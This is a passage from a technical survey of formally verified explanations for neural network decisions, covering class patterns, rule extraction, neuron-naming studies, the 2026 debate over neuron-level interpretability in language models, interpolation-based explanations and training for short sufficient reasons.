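Coarsen applies the deletion loop to neurons. In the example network, it starts from "N11 on, N21 on, N22 off". It can free N11, because N11 is always on when N21 is. It has to keep N21, because freeing it would leave only "N22 off", which the tie at (1, 0.5) also satisfies. It can then free N22, which leaves "N21 on".

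StochCoarsen frees many neurons at once. In each round, it keeps each remaining neuron with probability θ and frees the others. If the verifier proves that the guarantee holds for the shorter pattern, the next round starts from that pattern. Otherwise, StochCoarsen draws again. If the guarantee needs s particular neurons, a draw keeps all of them with probability θˢ. Setting θ = e^(−1/s) makes this probability e⁻¹, so roughly one draw in three succeeds. Nobody knows s in advance, so StochCoarsen lowers θ after a success and raises it after a failure. For n neurons, the expected number of verifier calls grows in proportion to s · log n, which is better than Coarsen's n calls only if s is much smaller than n.

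OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples to decide which neurons to keep. As in the search for smallest explanations, each adversarial example must differ from a correct pattern in at least one neuron. OptAdvPrune attacks the training images, collects all the neurons that differ in at least one adversarial example, and calls the verifier only at the end.

The result is an estimate of what Geng and colleagues call essential neurons, those that belong to at least one minimal pattern. In the example network, the tie at (1, 0.5) differs from the class pattern only at N21, so N21 is certainly essential. The input (0.5, 0.4) gets class 2 and differs from it at both N21 and N22, so OptAdvPrune would also collect N22, although "N21 on" is enough without it.

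The estimate can also miss neurons if the attacks don't find the right examples. On a small network for diagnosing breast cancer, OptAdvPrune collected 43 neurons for one class, but these included only 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern.

On a digit network with four layers of 256 neurons, the methods gave these patterns for the digit 0:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of a 0 covered |
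|---|---|---|---|
| Original class pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

For the digits 1 and 4, Coarsen's patterns had 491 and 506 neurons and covered 98.6% and 97.5% of the test images. Covering nearly all the images of a digit with one proved condition would be a large advance on the 2022 result, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The paper counts a pattern as verified whether the guarantee holds everywhere or only within a radius of a reference input, and it does not specify which applies to the digits. Also, for the digit 1 and the same δ, the original pattern that Coarsen starts from covers 70% of the test images, compared with 84% in the 2022 paper.

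Some of the 480 neurons in Coarsen's "minimal" pattern may be unnecessary, because Coarsen keeps a neuron if the verifier has no answer after five minutes. Geng and colleagues describe StochCoarsen's patterns as minimal too, but its 33 verifier calls are too few to prove this, since a proof would need a separate counterexample for each of the 532 neurons.

Geng and colleagues estimate that Coarsen made the covered region for the digit 0 about 10⁸ times larger. They compare the volumes of boxes fitted to the region before and after. The box has one dimension for each of an image's 784 pixels, so each side grew by only 2.4% on average. The share of test images covered is a more useful measure.

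### From aircraft advisories to a large image network

With fewer inputs, it is possible to draw the regions. Geng and colleagues plotted one type of head-on encounter for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and calculated how much of the "weak left" advisory's area each kind of condition covers:

| Condition | Share of the "weak left" area covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference inputs | 4.23% |
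| Separate patterns for the three inputs and their surroundings | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.61% |
| One pattern from all "weak left" inputs | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after coarsening | 32.43% |

Most of the gain comes from using more inputs to find the pattern, and coarsening adds another six percentage points. Two thirds of the area remains uncovered, even in this slice of the input space. The area has an irregular shape, so covering the rest would probably take several patterns.

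VGG-19, a network that recognises objects in photographs, is far too large for this kind of proof. Geng and colleagues used OptAdvPrune to estimate patterns for five of its classes, looking only at the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. For box turtles, OptAdvPrune shortened the pattern only slightly, from 1,978 neurons to 1,863.

They tested these patterns in two ways. First, they removed all the neurons outside a pattern and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas of an image that most affect a score. It highlighted nearly the same areas as before the removal. Then they generated 100 adversarial examples for each of a selection of correctly classified photographs. All of them violated the pattern of the original class. This is encouraging, but the attacks only tried to change the class. An attacker who knew the pattern could also try to satisfy it, and only a proof could rule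 out success.

### NeuroLogic: from patterns to rules

The proved patterns are definitions that a computer can check, but a person can do little with a list of 480 neurons. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, tried to turn patterns into readable rules with a method called NeuroLogic:

1. Compute the class patterns, and select the neurons in one layer that are on for a particular class and not for the others.
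2. In the layer before, find the neurons that contribute most to the selected ones, measured by weight times output and averaged over the class.
3. Give each of these neurons a threshold t. The program chooses the t that maximises the share of the class with an output of at least t plus the share of other inputs with an output below t.
4. Treat "output at least t" as a hidden predicate, a condition that is true or false for each input. Record every combination of true and false predicates that occurs in the class, and join the combinations with "or".

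The first test used measurements of iris flowers and a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons. After some merging, the rule for the species setosa was "P3 and P10 and P11", where each P is a hidden predicate. The species versicolor had no predicates of its own, and its rule required only that five predicates of the other species be false. The rules made as many errors of each kind as the network did.

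Here the predicates belong to the first hidden layer, so each is a linear inequality in the four flower measurements. To make the inequalities easier to read, Geng and colleagues searched for boxes that contain many known flowers and roughly satisfy them. For setosa, a single upper limit on petal length was enough. The search checks only some corners of each box and allows violations, so the final rule describes the known flowers but is not guaranteed to hold for others.

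The rules for digits are much longer. Each class has about 18 predicates, which occur in an average of 1,636 combinations per class. The program assigns a digit only if the image fits the rules of exactly one class. It got 89.4% of the test images right, compared with 97.6% for the network. The predicates are easier to picture because their weights form an image, such as one that resembles the upper half of a 5 and another that resembles the lower half. When Geng and colleagues replaced the predicates with a simple comparison against these images, accuracy fell to 83.4%.

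For ResNet50, a large network that classifies photographs, NeuroLogic used the last layer before the scores. With 15 predicates and an average of 236 combinations per class, the rules were 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the network. To find out what a predicate means, the program covers the part of the photograph where the neuron responds most strongly and checks whether the predicate becomes false. A person then looks at these parts in many photographs and names what they have in common.

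One resulting rule, "nose and ears and legs, therefore English springer", fits all 892 photographs of this breed that Geng and colleagues counted. Taken literally, the rule also fits every other breed of dog. The network tells breeds apart, so if the rule works, its predicates must respond to something more specific than their labels describe. The labels also depend on who interprets the predicates. For garbage trucks, one passage of the paper describes predicate 1196 as responding to the surroundings, such as the road, and another describes it as responding to the body of the truck.

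### Checking the names of neurons

A neuron's name is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron responds to new images. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, using a network that recognises ten types of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of 64 neurons near the output, a program compared images that activated the neuron strongly with images that activated it weakly or not at all. It then searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for the one that best separated the two groups. The researchers then collected new images of that category from Google.

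They considered 20 of the names confirmed. These three neurons show how much the results varied:

| Name of the neuron | New images of this category that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| building | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| dishcloth and toaster | 16.0% | 39.1% |

The name "dishcloth and toaster" separated the original images almost perfectly but failed on new ones. With two million categories to choose from, a program can easily find one that fits by chance. "Building" is among the confirmed names, but the neuron given that name also responds to most images of other things.

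Even the name "crosswalk" would mislead someone who read it as part of a rule. If one image in ten showed a crosswalk, only about a quarter of the images that activate this neuron would contain one. To address this, Dalal and colleagues propose giving each name an error margin, so that users know how likely the name is to apply when the neuron is active. They also expect groups of neurons to be more informative than single ones. A class pattern uses such groups, but naming each neuron separately does not explain what a combination means.

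### The dispute about neurons in language models

Researchers studying the internals of large models had mostly stopped trying to explain them through single neurons. Anthropic (2023), the AI company, argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Its best-known example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

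In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

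Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4%. Some apparent mixtures develop during training as a neuron begins responding to related inputs. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

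Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak responses get. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, distinguish what activates a neuron from what it contributes to the output. They accept that a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, but find that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds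 the name "John".

A neuron in an activation pattern can have a clear effect and still be hard to use in a rule about inputs. The "John" neuron's contribution is easy to understand and could help explain why the model gives a certain answer. But if "this neuron is active" were translated into a condition on the input, that condition would have to cover both password cracking and the Gospels.

In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their activity therefore gives information about whether a text is harmful, but there are too many exceptions for it to be a guarantee.

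The number of neurons is another obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In one of their tests, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete description would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron had a clear name.

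All these results come from measurements on samples of text, whereas a class pattern can come with a proof. Extending the proofs to language models would also require redefining the patterns, because neurons in many of these models multiply two values instead of applying ReLU. Their output can be positive or negative, so simply labeling them on or off no longer describes what they do.

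## 2025 to 2026: explanations of any shape, computed by fixing hidden neurons

Class patterns need translating before a person can apply them to an input, and abductive explanations fix features at single values. A research group at the University of Lugano combines the two approaches. Its programs compute conditions of any shape on the inputs, and the newest program uses the states of the hidden neurons to handle deep networks.

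In the first section's example network, the fixed value x2 = −1 covers 0% of the box, the interval x2 < 0 covers 50%, and the relation 3·x1 > 7·x2 covers 61%, which is all of class 1.

### Widening single values into intervals

An interval explanation gives a range for each feature it mentions. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* describes a program that starts from an abductive explanation and widens its features one at a time. In one example, a student's grade depends on the higher of an optional project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A mark of at least 7 but below 9 is a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and "quiz = 5 and project = 8" alone guarantees it. The program moves each mark in this explanation up and down in steps of 0.2 for as long as the B remains certain, ending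 with a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8.

The true upper limits are just below 6.67 and 9. Smaller steps get closer to these limits but need more solver calls. In tests on 38 datasets, the program averaged about seven seconds per explanation, but all the models were random forests (groups of decision trees) rather than neural networks.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) replaces the steps with optimisation and also applies the method to ReLU networks. Its program, Onestep, finds the lowest value above the original at which the decision can change, and stops just short of it. For x2 at the input (0.5, −0.6), that value is 0 because of the tie at (0, 0), so a single query gives x2 < 0, whereas steps of 0.25 would have stopped at −0.1.

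The result still depends on which feature the program widens first. At (1, 0.2), the abductive explanation has to fix both features. If the program widens x1 first, x1 can fall to just above 0.47 and x2 can then fall to −1 but not rise, so the explanation covers 32% of the box. If it widens x2 first, x2 can rise to just below 3/7, but x1 must then stay at 1, so the explanation is only a line.

Twostep, the other program by Rocha Filho and colleagues, widens every feature only part of the way at first, then widens them further in a second pass. If the first pass goes halfway and starts with x2, the program ends with x1 above 0.87 and x2 below 0.37, which covers 9% of the box. Across twelve datasets, Twostep covered up to 72.6% more inputs than Onestep and took 55.65% longer. But at (1, 0.2), no interval explanation can cover more than 32% of the box, while the relation 3·x1 > 7·x2 covers 61%.

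### Taking the explanation from a single proof

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, obtain such relations from a proof that the decision is correct. For the input (0.5, −0.6), the solver receives two groups of constraints:

- input constraints: x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.6
- network constraints: the network, the permitted range of the inputs and the negated decision, y1 ≤ y2

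The groups conflict because the network assigns this input to class 1. An interpolant between them is therefore a correct explanation, since the original input satisfies it and every input that satisfies it gets class 1. The groups share only the variables x1 and x2, so the interpolant is a condition on the inputs, and the program does not have to test the features one by one.

Suppose the solver finds this proof:

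1. N12 cannot be on, because that requires x1 + x2 > 0, and here x1 + x2 = −0.1.
2. N11 cannot be off, because that requires x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and here x1 − x2 = 1.1.
3. With N11 on and N12 off, N21 is positive and N22 is zero, so y1 is greater than y2.

Step 2 would work for any input whose difference x1 − x2 is above zero, not just for 1.1. Interpolation programs differ in how much of this leeway they use. Labbaf and colleagues tried five variants and named them by logical strength, where a stronger formula is more restrictive and covers fewer inputs. Four of them give these results for the proof above:

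| Variant | Explanation | Share of the box covered |
|---|---|---|
| stronger | x1 = 0.5 and x2 ≤ −0.6 | none |
| strong | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.1 and x1 + x2 ≤ −0.1 | 8% |
| mid | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.55 and x1 + x2 ≤ −0.05 | 19% |
| weak | x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 25% |

The "stronger" variant keeps a separate limit for each input, and "strong" adds these limits together. The "weak" variant extends to the network's own limit, and "mid" stops halfway. The "weaker" variant can join several alternatives with "or", so its regions can have dents, but this small proof has no alternatives to join.

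The weak explanation is the pattern "N11 on and N12 off", written in terms of the inputs. It covers only half as much as the interval x2 < 0, so a freer shape does not guarantee a larger region. A different proof of the same decision could have produced the explanation 3·x1 > 7·x2, which covers all of class 1. The solver stops at the first proof it finds, however small the resulting region. The survey by Kolárik and colleagues calls interpolation algorithms "blind" because they use no information about neural networks or the shape a user would like.

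### Heart attacks, obesity and digits

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three networks. The first predicts a high or low risk of heart attack from 13 medical features and has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The second assigns people to one of seven obesity levels from 15 features, with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons. The third recognises handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. In the table, "released" is the average share of features that the explanation no longer fixes at their original values.

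| Variant | Heart attack: released | Heart attack: inequalities | Obesity: released | Obesity: inequalities | Digits: released | Digits: inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0% | 20.1 | 0% | 29.0 | 0% | 927.3 |
| strong | 97% | 51.0 | 72% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| mid | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weak | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 46.1 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weaker | 100% | 198.2 | 100% | 64.1 | 100% | 67,330.6 |

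Computing an explanation took about 0.04 seconds for heart attacks, 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for obesity and 10 seconds for digits, and the variants took similar times.

The lengths of the strong, mid and weak explanations are almost exactly the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests they typically contain one inequality for the state of each hidden neuron and one for each rival class. If so, each explanation stays inside a single region where the network is linear, as in the small example, even though the method allows any shape.

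For comparison, Labbaf and colleagues also computed abductive and interval explanations for the heart-attack network. They computed the intervals with their own program, which used the verifier Marabou and limited how many times it tried to widen each feature's interval.

| Explanation | Features released | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
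| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant (weak) | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interpolant comes from one proof, so it needs only one solver call. However, it is about six times as long as the abductive explanation, and each of its inequalities can combine all 13 features. The interpolant and interval regions usually overlapped only partly. Interpolation can also start from an interval explanation instead of a single input. This always enlarged the region, but the explanation had 63.5 inequalities on average and took 2.5 seconds to compute.

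### Removing inequalities and focusing on two features

The program can shorten an explanation by computing an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the inequalities that still conflicts with the network constraints. Dropping an inequality can enlarge the region but never shrink it. A quick search may leave unnecessary inequalities, while a thorough search continues until it can remove no more.

In the example, the strong explanation consists of x1 − x2 ≥ 1.1 and x1 + x2 ≤ −0.1. Either condition is enough alone, because each forces x2 below zero, so the program can drop one, which raises the coverage from 8% to 20%. The weak explanation needs both of its conditions, because its limits have no slack. Strong explanations also shrank more in the heart-attack results, where the thorough search shortened them from 51 to 3.8 inequalities and weak ones from 51 to 6.4. This search took about 17 seconds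 per strong explanation and 8 seconds per weak one. The quick search took less than a second but still left 39 to 45 inequalities.

An explanation with four inequalities is short enough to print, but the thorough search finished in time only for the smallest network. For obesity, it did not finish the 50 test inputs in two hours, and the quick search removed only a few inequalities. For digits, even the quick search timed out, except with the variant that releases no features.

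Another option is to interpolate over two chosen features and keep the rest fixed at the patient's own values. This gives a two-dimensional picture that a doctor can compare with the network's actual boundary between high and low risk. In a slice for age and blood pressure, after thorough shortening, these explanations were larger than slices of the full explanations in 84% of cases and not comparable in the other 16%.

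One of these pictures links high risk to increasing age and decreasing blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues present it as an example of relations that resemble real-world phenomena, but high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor, so most people would expect risk to rise with blood pressure. The explanation is still correct about the network on this one patient's slice, and it could help a doctor notice that the network has learned something questionable.

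### Why depth was a problem

Labbaf and colleagues compared the running time of interpolation with that of VeriX, which frees pixels one at a time. They resized digit images to between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels. VeriX slowed down sharply as the images grew, because it needs a query for every pixel. The time for interpolation changed little. When they added hidden layers instead, interpolation slowed down much more than VeriX. They had used OpenSMT, a general-purpose solver with no special methods for neural networks.

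If the solver guesses the wrong state for a neuron, it may split many later neurons before it finds the conflict. This can happen even though the query fixes every input and running the network on that input takes almost no time.

### Guiding the solver

In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues published two methods that use what is already known about the input. Both first run the network on that input and record which hidden neurons are on and which are off.

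The first way is to guide the solver. Whenever it has to choose a case, it first tries the recorded state of the next undecided neuron, going through the network layer by layer. For (0.5, −0.6), it would try "N11 on", then "N12 off", "N21 on" and "N22 off". The solver can abandon any of these choices if they lead to a conflict, so guidance cannot make an incorrect explanation pass.

For each suggestion γ, the program adds a new yes/no variable g and the rule "if g, then γ". This doesn't change whether the problem has a solution, because g can always be false. The solver tries "g is true" before it uses its usual strategy for choosing cases. Kolárik and colleagues implemented this in two solvers, Z3 and OpenSMT, and report that it made explanations orders of magnitude faster to compute. An earlier solver, MathSAT5, allowed suggestions only for the values of variables already in the problem.

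### Fixing neurons and keeping the guarantee

The second way is to fix neurons, which removes cases. If a neuron is on at the input, the program replaces its ReLU with its plain sum, and if the neuron is off, with zero. This creates a restricted network that is easier to analyse but differs from the original wherever a fixed neuron would have changed state.

An explanation of the restricted network can therefore be wrong about the original. With all four neurons fixed at their states for (0.5, −0.6), N12 is always zero, and the restricted network predicts class 1 whenever x1 > x2. The original network assigns (1, 0.8) to class 2, although x1 > x2 there too. The program solves this by adding the states of the fixed neurons to the explanation:

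final explanation = explanation of the restricted network + states of the fixed neurons

Here, the added condition "N12 off", or x1 + x2 ≤ 0, excludes (1, 0.8).

Kolárik and colleagues prove that this always works. For any input that satisfies the final explanation, all fixed neurons have the assumed states, so the original and restricted networks compute the same scores and choose the same class. The explanation guarantees the class for the restricted network, so the original network must predict it too. The final explanation also covers at least one input, because the original input satisfies both parts.

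A neuron whose sum is close to zero changes state after a tiny change in the input, so fixing it could put the edge of the region right next to the input. The program can leave such neurons free, using a threshold such as 0.001. At (1, −1), the sum for N12 is exactly zero, and fixing all four neurons would limit the explanation to 25% of the box. With N12 free, the states of the other three neurons allow all of class 1.

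### Choosing the free neurons with an adversarial example

Leaving more neurons free allows a larger region but brings back some of the case splits. To choose which neurons to leave free, Kolárik and colleagues use an adversarial example. They find it with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most reduces confidence in the original class, while keeping it within a small distance of the starting point. The program leaves free every hidden neuron whose state differs between the original input and the adversarial example, and fixes the others. The idea is that neurons that change state across the boundary are needed to describe it.

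In the example network, the inputs (0.5, −0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), the second of which is in class 2, illustrate this, although they are further apart than an attack would normally allow. N11 is on at both inputs and the other three neurons change state, so the program fixes only N11. Since N11 is on throughout class 1, the explanation could in principle cover the entire class, whereas fixing all four neurons limits it to 25% of the box.

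This combined method also guides the solver on all neurons. The attack does not affect correctness, because the theorem holds for any choice of fixed neurons. A poor adversarial example can only make the explanation smaller or slower to compute.

### Tests on networks with up to 14 layers

Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer on digits, traffic signs, small photographs and the two medical datasets. The image networks had 1 to 14 layers. The medical networks had at most 8, because deeper ones often failed to train. For each network, they computed explanations for 100 inputs, with a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation.

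| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Unguided (2025) | never finished beyond four layers |
| Guiding all neurons | handled deeper networks than the unguided method |
| Fixing all neurons | fastest on medical data and traffic signs, but timed out on deeper networks for digits and photographs |
| Combined method | usually fastest or second fastest |

The timeouts after fixing all neurons are unexpected, because the restricted network is linear and has no cases left to split. Kolárik and colleagues attribute them to the part of OpenSMT that handles linear constraints. The interpolation variant had little effect on speed, except that the combined method was slower with "weaker" interpolants.

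On images, VeriX was much slower than the new methods. On the heart-attack data, it was slightly faster than all of them, because the data has only 13 features and so requires few queries. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods timed out. Fixing all neurons still worked well for traffic signs. VeriX still did well on medical data but failed in most of the image tests.

VeriX is no longer the fastest method of its kind. Kolárik and colleagues tried to include its successor, VeriX+, but could run it only on simple benchmarks with shallow networks. They left for later a comparison with the abstraction method from *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The results show that interpolation can now work on deep networks, but not how it compares with the best methods that fix input features.

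### Do fixed neurons make the explanations smaller?

Fixing neurons adds conditions, so one would expect it to shrink the covered region. Kolárik and colleagues checked this on heart-attack networks with one to four layers by testing whether one explanation's region contains another's. With strong interpolants, they found the opposite:

- The unguided and guided explanations were equivalent in 98% of cases.
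- Fixing all neurons gave a region that contained the guided one in every case.
- The combined method's region contained the guided one in 95% of cases.
- The region from fixing all neurons contained the combined method's region in 98% of cases.

The researchers suggest that the region with the recorded states is still large, and that interpolation works better with fewer cases to consider. The example network points to another reason. Without fixing any neurons, the strong explanation is x1 − x2 ≥ 1.1 and x1 + x2 ≤ −0.1. Fixing N12 adds the exact condition for N12 to be off, x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so interpolation no longer has to produce a narrower version of it. Coverage rises from 8% to 10%.

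"More general" therefore means more general than explanations that were probably limited to one linear region. With every neuron fixed, a program could skip the solver and simply add to the recorded states one inequality per rival class, requiring the predicted class to score higher. Gopinath and colleagues do this when the states alone do not guarantee the decision. No other explanation that includes all these states can cover more. Interpolation can add coverage only if some neurons stay free, but in these tests the combined method rarely covered anything that fixing all neurons did not.

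The containment checks also stop at four layers, because the unguided method never finished on deeper networks and the checks became very slow. A network with 14 layers of 50 neurons has 700 neuron states to fix, so its explanations could again cover only tiny regions, the problem Gopinath and colleagues warned about. Kolárik and colleagues do not report how many real images satisfy their explanations for deep networks.

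They compare explanations of three digits by showing how dark each pixel can become. By this measure, explanations with all neurons fixed allow more change than guided ones, and VeriX allows only a few isolated pixels to turn black. However, most pixels in these images are already black, and the comparison does not show whether VeriX allows them to become white.

### Explaining a network layer by layer

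Kolárik and colleagues also tested fixed neurons in a method that doesn't use interpolation. It treats the network as a process that moves from one layer to the next and looks for an invariant, a statement about the neurons' values in each layer that meets three requirements:

1. It holds for the input at the start.
2. If it holds in one layer, it also holds in the next.
3. If it holds at the end, the network predicts the required class.

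For (0.5, −0.6), an invariant could be that N11 is at least 1 and N12 is zero after the first hidden layer, and that N21 is at least 0.5 and N22 is zero after the second. The first condition implies the second, which guarantees class 1.

The program tries simple limits such as "this neuron is at most 3" and keeps those that pass the checks. This gives researchers more control over the form of the explanation than interpolation does, but the method's success depends heavily on which forms of statement it is allowed to try. Fixing neurons made the method much faster on the medical data, where it mostly timed out otherwise. It timed out on all the image tests.

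### Formulas of hundreds of megabytes

The explanations can be far too large to read. A VeriX explanation takes a few kilobytes, while Kolárik and colleagues report tens or hundreds of megabytes for some of theirs. Even the digit explanations from 2025, with 209 inequalities over 784 pixels, can contain more than 160,000 coefficients.

The group argues that people don't need to read the formula, because a program can extract simpler information from it. In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues propose three geometric methods for explanations whose regions are convex.

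The first is to look for the longest straight line inside the region. The program picks many random pairs of points on the region's surface and keeps the pair that is furthest apart. Since the region has no dents, the class stays the same along the whole line between them. For age and cholesterol in the heart-attack data, scaled to values between 0 and 1, one such line is

0.3 ≤ age ≤ 1 and cholesterol = −0.096 · age + 0.24

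A doctor can read this easily, and the network's decision is guaranteed on the line. But a line covers no area, so the result has the same weakness as the fixed value x2 = −1. The line's direction also means little if the region is almost round, because lines in other directions are then nearly as long. Leopardi and colleagues test for this, and four of their examples were too round.

The second method finds the point in the region that is closest to an all-black image. For digits, this shows which pixels have to stay bright, and it takes only a few seconds. Unlike a heat map of important pixels, the resulting image is an input with a guaranteed class. Strong explanations gave clear, dense digits and weak ones gave sparse, fuzzy images, so Leopardi and colleagues consider the strong ones more suitable. However, strong explanations cover less of the input space and stay closer to the original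 image, so their pictures will naturally look more like digits.

The third method estimates how much of the input space an explanation covers, by drawing random inputs and counting how many satisfy it. For the heart-attack network with one hidden layer, the averages were:

| Variant | Share of the whole input space | Share of a slice with two features |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.00077% | 0% |
| mid | 0.034% | 34% |
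| weak | 0.35% | 49% |

The shares in the middle column are small partly because there are 13 features. Even a box that spans 65% of each feature's range covers only about 0.35% of the space. Many of the strong explanations have no volume because they fix at least one feature at a single value.

With 100,000 random inputs, an estimate for the whole space took 3.6 seconds and had an average error of 15%. With ten million, it took 97 seconds and the error fell to 1%. Random inputs would not work for images, because even a region spanning 90% of the range of each of 784 pixels would contain only about one in 10³⁶ random images.

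A two-feature slice of an explanation keeps all other features at their original values, so it does not show what happens when those change. A two-feature projection shows every pair of values that occurs anywhere in the explanation's region, which can make the region look much larger than it is. In the examples by Labbaf and colleagues, the projection of the "weaker" explanations filled the entire picture, although the explanations did not cover the entire input space.

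Leopardi and colleagues intend these methods for people such as physicians, who can use them without knowing logic, but they report no test with physicians.

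## 2025 to 2026: training networks to give short sufficient reasons

The solver-based methods explain networks that developers trained only for accuracy. If guaranteeing such a network's decision requires fixing 400 pixels, a better search will find those pixels sooner but can't shorten the explanation. Training might shorten it by producing a network whose decisions can be guaranteed by fixing fewer features.

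### Adversarial training and shorter explanations

A side experiment in the VeriX+ paper gave an early sign that training matters. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a digit network with 20 hidden neurons, using adversarial training for the second. After every pass through the data, they slightly changed each image in a random half of the training set to cause a wrong decision, and mixed the results with the unchanged images. They computed explanations at a perturbation radius of 5%, for 300 images in each of eight groups.

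| Test images | Normal: pixels | Adversarial: pixels | Normal: empty explanations | Adversarial: empty explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, classified correctly | 177 | 128 | 4% | 52.3% |
| Original, classified incorrectly | 399 | 311 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Attacked, classified correctly | 466 | 299 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Attacked, classified incorrectly | 562 | 536 | 0% | 0.3% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on original images from 93.76% to 92.85%. On attacked images, accuracy rose from 23.66% to 82.66%.

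The averages in the first row, 177 and 128 pixels, leave out images with empty explanations, so they cover different sets of images, 288 for the normal network and only 143 for the other. If empty explanations count as zero pixels, the averages become 170 and 61. The other network's explanations are shorter either way, but the comparison includes only one network of each kind.

Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches the network which pixels contain the key information. A simpler account fits the numbers equally well. At a radius of 5%, a pixel has to stay fixed only if small changes can alter the decision, and adversarial training directly reduces the effect of small changes. Similarly, the example network's explanation at (1, −1) was empty at small radii, even though the decision depends on x2. Separating the two accounts would require comparing the networks when free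 pixels can take any value.

Robust training also doesn't help much if the verifier can't finish, as with the largest digit network that De Palma and colleagues explained.

### Sufficient subset training

In the same paper as their complexity results, Bassan and colleagues made short explanations an explicit goal of training. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a finished network is intractable in general, so they trained the network to supply a short one itself. In their method, sufficient subset training (SST), a network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers:

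- the usual class scores
- a number between 0 and 1 for every input feature

The features whose number reaches a threshold τ, normally 0.5, form the explanation. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. Run the network on the input, and record the predicted class c and the selected features S.
2. Build a masked input that keeps the features in S and replaces all the others.
3. Run the network on the masked input.
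4. Adjust the weights to reduce the combined loss.

The loss is

prediction error + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss

The prediction error compares the first run's prediction with the correct label. The faithfulness loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to class c in the second run. The size loss adds up the numbers for all the features. Without it, training could select every feature, because the complete input is always sufficient. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and searched for a good value of ξ, which was 10⁻⁷ for handwritten digits.

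The replacement values can be a fixed baseline such as black, random values, or values from an attack meant to change the decision. These choices correspond to the three kinds of sufficient reason. The table shows the faithfulness loss, computed with natural logarithms, that each choice would give for the example network at (1, −1) if the selection were x2 alone or x1 alone.

| Replacement | Keep x2 = −1 | Keep x1 = 1 |
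|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, −1): class 1, loss 0.31 | (1, 0): class 1, loss 0.44 |
| One random value | (0.6, −1): class 1, loss 0.18 | (1, 0.8): class 2, loss 0.78 |
| Worst value in the range | (0, −1): class 1, loss 0.31 | (1, 1): class 2, loss 0.91 |

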